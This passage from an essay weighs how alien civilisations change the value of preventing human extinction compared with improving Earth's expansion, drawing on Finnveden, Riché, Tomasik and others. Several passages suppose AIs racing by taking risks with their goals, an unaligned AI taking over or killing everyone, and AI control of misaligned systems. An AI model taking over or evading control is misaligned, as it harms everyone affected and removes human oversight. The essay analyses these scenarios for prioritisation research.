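The AI reduces expected suffering by taking the risk, whatever its rival does. But if the rival reasons the same way, expected suffering is 0.91, which is worse than the 0.85 if both were careful. Oesterheld thinks this problem could be worse for AIs than for countries building AI, because the goals of two AIs could differ much more than those of two human groups. An AI facing a rival with very strange goals has less to lose by taking risks with its own goals. On the other hand, AIs may be better at negotiating.

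He concludes that such races cast doubt on the case for colonizing space as the lesser evil, because a compassionate AI might not stay compassionate while keeping others out. Adding another AI to a crowded universe could also make the races worse for everyone.

Competitive pressure should be weaker between distant civilizations than between rivals on Earth. Civilizations that meet after hundreds of millions of years may both have run out of major improvements to make, in which case a careful one would have had time to catch up. A strong defensive advantage would also help, because a somewhat weaker civilization could still hold its territory. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could stop competition from producing a future almost nobody would have chosen: a strong defensive advantage, world government, and strong multilateral coordination.

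### Hanson's billion years

Robin Hanson's *What Is At Stake?*, published on Overcoming Bias, divides Earth's influence on the future into two periods. For about the next billion years, give or take a factor of ten, our descendants live without meeting aliens, and their own experience is at stake. After that, Hanson expects them to meet perhaps hundreds of alien civilizations, and the stake becomes how much human attitudes influence the resulting mix of cultures. He thinks humanity should try to become worth imitating.

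This relies on the disputed argument that humanity appeared unusually early because aliens will soon fill the universe. In the sparser of Cook's two worlds, Earth would probably not see another civilization for about 20 billion years, so the first period would matter much more. Hanson also expects the universe to be full of creatures who choose to live, whatever humans do. That would not reassure someone focused on reducing suffering, because simulated animals and software that feels pain may have no way to choose.

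If he is right about the mixture, the eventual amount of suffering depends less on how much space Earth claims than on whether other civilizations adopt its concern for suffering. Suppose 100 equally large cultures, including Earth's, blend completely and contribute equally. Earth would then have 1% of the influence over 100 times as much space, which is as much total influence as full control of its own territory. Concern for suffering could spread further than that if adopting it took as few resources as the anaesthetic in the trading example. It could also die out if civilizations that ignored suffering kept outcompeting the others.

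## Does this change which risks are worth reducing?

People who want to improve the long-term future can try to make Earth's civilization more likely to survive and expand, for example by preventing a pandemic or nuclear war that would kill everyone. Or they can try to make that expansion better, by aligning AI or spreading concern for suffering among the people who will direct the expansion. The existence of other colonizers greatly changes the value of the first kind of work but barely affects the value of the second.

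In the net-effect formula, making an expansion more likely gains u_i − f·u_A per unit of space, which depends on the displaced share f, while making the expansion better changes only u_i. If doctors stop a pandemic that would have killed everyone, part of the space this saves for humanity would have gone to other colonizers anyway. If engineers fix a flaw that would have made an expanding AI cruel to its own software, the AI would have held the same space either way, so other colonizers don't affect the comparison.

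AI safety includes both kinds of work. An AI that kills everyone and then breaks down leaves space open to other civilizations, as a pandemic that kills everyone would, so preventing that outcome counts as survival work.

Competition with other civilizations also reduces V, to about 5% of the reachable universe in Finnveden's model, which affects both kinds of work equally. He considers this factor of 20 mostly negligible because estimates of the size of the future already differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

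### How much survival work loses

Finnveden's multipliers for survival work all come from 1 − 0.64·(a/v), where a/v is the value aliens would create with each unit of space divided by the value Earth would create with it. For someone who expects Earth's expansion to be good, survival work is worth 36% of its usual value if a/v is 1, about 70% if it is 0.5, and 164% if it is −1.

These multipliers apply only to extinction. Most of the disasters that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors, who might rebuild with worse values or race each other to build AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. Other colonizers don't reduce the value of preventing these catastrophes, because the survivors' descendants could still expand into space. If preventing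 extinction is worth 1 and preventing lesser catastrophes adds 0.5, equally good aliens reduce the first value to 0.36 and the total from 1.5 to 0.86, so pandemic prevention keeps 57% of its value rather than 36%.

DiGiovanni, in a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, doubts that this does much to strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Someone who mainly wants to prevent lesser catastrophes should target those directly, and the best way to do that is probably not the best way to prevent extinction.

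### Riché's ranking

In a 2025 post subtitled "Lower Extinction-Risk Priority, Higher Alignment-Risk Priority", Riché argues for this change in priorities from two premises, the Civ-Saturation and Civ-Similarity hypotheses. If other civilizations would replace 75% of the value of Earth's expansion, as his model assumes, preventing extinction is worth 75% less.

The table shows his model's results when an AI has an even chance of being aligned. Each figure is the gain in value per unit change in the relevant probability.

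| Work | If nobody else is coming | If others replace 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Making an expansion more likely to be aligned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the effort on each | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Alignment work's advantage over extinction work grows from 1.5 times to 6 times because extinction work loses value, not because alignment work becomes more valuable in absolute terms. Riché also runs the model on the assumption that probabilities near 50% are easiest to change, which raises the advantage from about 1.8 times to about 7. If the chance of alignment is only 1%, it rises from about 4 times to about 16. Alignment work is ahead even without aliens, since saving humanity achieves little if an AI whose future Riché values at zero then takes over.

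He thinks the difference could matter to funders. By his count, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, spent 4.0% of its 2024 grant budget on biosecurity and pandemics and 18.4% on risks from advanced AI. However, a funder may also support pandemic prevention to protect people alive today, and that reason doesn't depend on whether aliens exist.

Riché also reconsiders priorities within AI safety, including AI control, which aims to keep a misaligned AI from doing harm even if nobody fixes its goals. Control works best on early, weak systems, which are also the least able to colonize space after killing everyone. If control saved humanity but people then built a stronger unaligned AI that expanded into space, control could do net harm, because that AI would take space from aliens who might have used it well. Riché calls this unlikely. Control could also give people more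 time, or let researchers use untrustworthy AIs for alignment research.

### If one of the premises fails

If few other civilizations would colonize the space Earth leaves empty, the discount on the value of preventing extinction is small. At a displaced share of 1%, the lowest limit Riché derives for people who count only their own choices, preventing extinction keeps at least 99% of its value.

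If others are coming but would not use space about as well as Earth, the result depends on how different they are. Riché's 50% confidence interval for their value per unit of resources, relative to Earth's, runs from 0.9 to 1.05, and his 80% interval from 0.25 to 2. At a displaced share of 84%, these limits give:

| Others' value relative to Earth's | Remaining value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|
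| 0.25 | 79% |
| 0.90 | 24% |
| 1.05 | 12% |
| 2.00 | −68% |

His wider interval therefore runs from a modest discount to the conclusion that human survival is bad. He calls these intervals speculative. Someone who maximizes expected value can use the average of the ratio and ignore the spread, but that average is a guess.

One commenter objected to the similarity premise because people can steer the human future but not alien ones. Riché replied that his hypothesis is about the expected value of each civilization, not how much anyone can change it. The objection still has some force, because if reformers would improve a surviving human civilization, the estimate for Earth should include that improvement, though alien civilizations may have reformers too.

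Whether aliens would do as well as humans also depends on whose values we use. Riché argues that an impartial person who values some things only because humans value them should also value things that aliens value only because they are aliens. People who reject this and judge by their own preferences after reflection, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz do, have more reason to rate aliens lower and to keep working to prevent human extinction.

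If either premise fails, making an expansion better is still just as valuable, but the claim that extinction work has become much less important by comparison also fails.

### Verdicts for different moral views

The table gives the net effect of human survival and expansion, assuming a displaced share of 64%. Earth's expected expansion, including the chance that an unaligned AI runs it, is worth +1 per unit of space to a hopeful classical utilitarian and −1 to a strongly suffering-focused person. "Better" and "worse" mean that the other colonizers score 0.5 higher or lower than Earth. The undecided person weights the two views equally.

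| | Others better | Others equal | Others worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful classical utilitarian | +0.04: almost indifferent | +0.36: favours survival, with a large discount | +0.68: favours survival |
| Strongly suffering-focused | −0.68: survival adds much suffering | −0.36: survival adds suffering | −0.04: almost indifferent |
| Undecided | −0.32: against survival | 0: neutral | +0.32: favours survival |

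The classical utilitarian turns against survival if the others are more than 1.56 times as good as Earth, which mirrors the suffering-focused person's threshold.

For the undecided person, the good and bad views of Earth's expansion cancel, so the verdict depends only on whether the other colonizers are better or worse. A higher displaced share strengthens the verdict, to ±0.42 at 84%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the other colonizers are worse, so they say that someone torn equally between optimism and pessimism should become more favourable to preventing extinction. Averaging the two views also assumes that their scores are on the same scale, which many philosophers would dispute.

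Improving Earth's expansion is worth the same in every column, but the two moral views may disagree about what counts as an improvement. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If so, alignment alone would not reduce suffering, and a suffering-focused person should work on reducing suffering within whatever expansion occurs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing an AI takeover is probably good even on the moral view most sceptical of work to prevent extinction. This disagreement is about u_H and u_U, so knowing how many aliens there are would not settle it.

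### When a suffering-focused person should favour survival

In Tomasik's second case, where the harm is 0.5 for humans and 1 for an unaligned AI or aliens, preventing extinction reduces suffering if Q, the chance that an unaligned AI takes control, is below 2f − 1. That limit is 28% if f, the displaced share, is 64%, and 68% if f is 84%. Someone who puts Q at 40% expects Earth to cause 0.7 units of harm. If f is 84%, others would cause 0.84 units in the same space, so this person should support pandemic prevention even while expecting a terrible future. If f is 64%, others would cause only 0.64 units, and survival would add a little suffering.

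Reducing the risk of an AI takeover also makes survival more attractive. If Q falls from 40% to 20%, Earth's expected harm falls to 0.6, so survival reduces suffering at either share.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give another possible reason to favour survival: humanity might relieve suffering that already exists in the universe. They roughly estimate, as an upper limit, that humanity would relieve about twice as much disvalue as it created. This depends on their guess that future spending will favour goals like ours by 40 to 1. DiGiovanni grants the other steps but thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone could justify, because people may try to help others by creating more lives, some of them miserable. At that ratio, humanity would relieve only half as much disvalue as it created.

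DiGiovanni considers wild animals on Earth one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humans to survive, since humans might eventually improve those animals' lives. But even a one-in-a-million chance of humans spreading wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets adds, on average, as much wildlife as Earth has now. If equally careless colonizers would otherwise have spread wildlife to 64% of those planets, the expected addition falls to 36% of Earth's wildlife.

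### Why Tomasik would cooperate anyway

Tomasik thinks space colonization would probably increase suffering, but he does not advise suffering-focused people to fight it. He expects someone to keep developing the necessary technology, and thinks that stopping everyone would take extreme measures. Those who continue will eventually hold most of the power, and they will tend to be the people who most want to colonize space. He prefers to offer them a compromise in which suffering-focused people accept expansion and its supporters take more care to prevent suffering.

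For example, suppose that opposition has a 1% chance of stopping an expansion that would cause 1 unit of suffering per unit of space, while cooperation has a 20% chance of cutting that suffering by 30%. If the space would otherwise stay empty, opposition prevents 0.01 units on average and cooperation prevents 0.06. If equally harmful colonizers would take 64% of the space anyway, opposition prevents 0.0036 units, while cooperation still prevents 0.06. A high displaced share therefore strengthens Tomasik's advice.

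Tomasik also compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both lose if both do it. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never exploited the other player first, though they did retaliate. Tomasik concludes that suffering-focused people should not be the first to work against supporters of colonization, but may temporarily withdraw cooperation if they get nothing in return. In the short term, the two sides could cancel their donations to opposing causes and instead fund a project they both support.

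The comparison is weaker if one side has little power, because supporters of colonization lose little when a small group stops cooperating. But Tomasik has another reason to cooperate that does not depend on bargaining power. He gives about a 30% chance that colonization would prevent more suffering than it caused, in which case cooperation would not have hindered it.

DiGiovanni also argues strongly against deliberately increasing the risk of extinction, even for people who would consider extinction good. Doing so would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, betray the trust of people who hold other values, and probably make non-extinction catastrophes more likely. Moral uncertainty and common sense are also reasons against it.

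### Could later generations make the decision?

Some people argue that humanity should survive because future generations will know more and can decide not to colonize space if it looks harmful. The value of being able to decide later is called option value. Tomasik doubts that future generations would choose well. He expects that most people, if they had a huge new source of computing power, would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

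Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a related objection. In their invented example, which uses a view focused on avoiding harm, colonizing space has a value of −10 if future agents are careful and −100 if they are indifferent. Careful agents could choose to stay home, but indifferent agents would go ahead, so having that choice prevents only the smaller harm.

Other colonizers reduce option value further. Suppose human expansion would produce −10, and others would take 64% of the space if humans stayed home. If the others would also produce −10 with all the space, staying home reduces the harm by only 3.6. If they would produce −100, staying home would lead to −64, so careful agents should expand and the option to stay home is worthless. Human survival would still be valuable in that case, because it would keep worse colonizers out.

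Caleb Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) argues for delay instead. Peppiatt holds that nobody should take an effectively irreversible step that carries a real risk of catastrophe if they can't reliably prevent it and could wait without losing comparable benefits. These steps would include launching self-replicating probes, seeding distant planets with microbes and founding independent colonies. Peppiatt thinks people may be able to govern settlement within the Solar System more reliably.

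Earth would lose little by waiting to colonize space, even in a crowded universe. If a billion-year delay loses about a sixth of the reachable volume, a 10,000-year delay loses about 0.0002% of it. But when the displaced share is high, the precautionary argument does not support never colonizing, because leaving space to unknown colonizers also risks catastrophic suffering, and Earth could not reverse that decision after they arrived.

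### Are the estimates too fragile to use?

DiGiovanni thinks comparisons of future suffering are too fragile to support a strong view about extinction, because humans are the only known species from which to predict how space colonizers would behave. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they show a degree of proactive aggression unique among primates. DiGiovanni suggests focusing on the quality of future lives instead of trying to change the probability of extinction in either direction.

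The fragility matters most to suffering-focused people. In the earlier example with an even chance that an unaligned AI takes over, Earth's expansion adds 0.11 units of suffering per unit of space if the displaced share is 64%, and removes 0.09 if it is 84%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point therefore changes suffering by about 0.001 units, in an unknown direction. If Earth is almost certain to expand, making its expansion 1% less harmful prevents 0.0075 units at either share. Making expansion less harmful therefore achieves more, unless raising the chance of survival by one point is more than about seven times as easy as reducing the harm by 1%.

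For a hopeful classical utilitarian, the uncertainty mostly affects how much survival is worth. Preventing extinction remains good across Finnveden's range of 50% to 80% for the displaced share, unless the other colonizers are at least 1.25 times as good as Earth.

Work on improving the quality of the future is also uncertain, however. Nobody knows whether persuading people today to care about suffering will affect how their descendants treat software in other galaxies. Later generations could at least observe whether humanity survived a pandemic.
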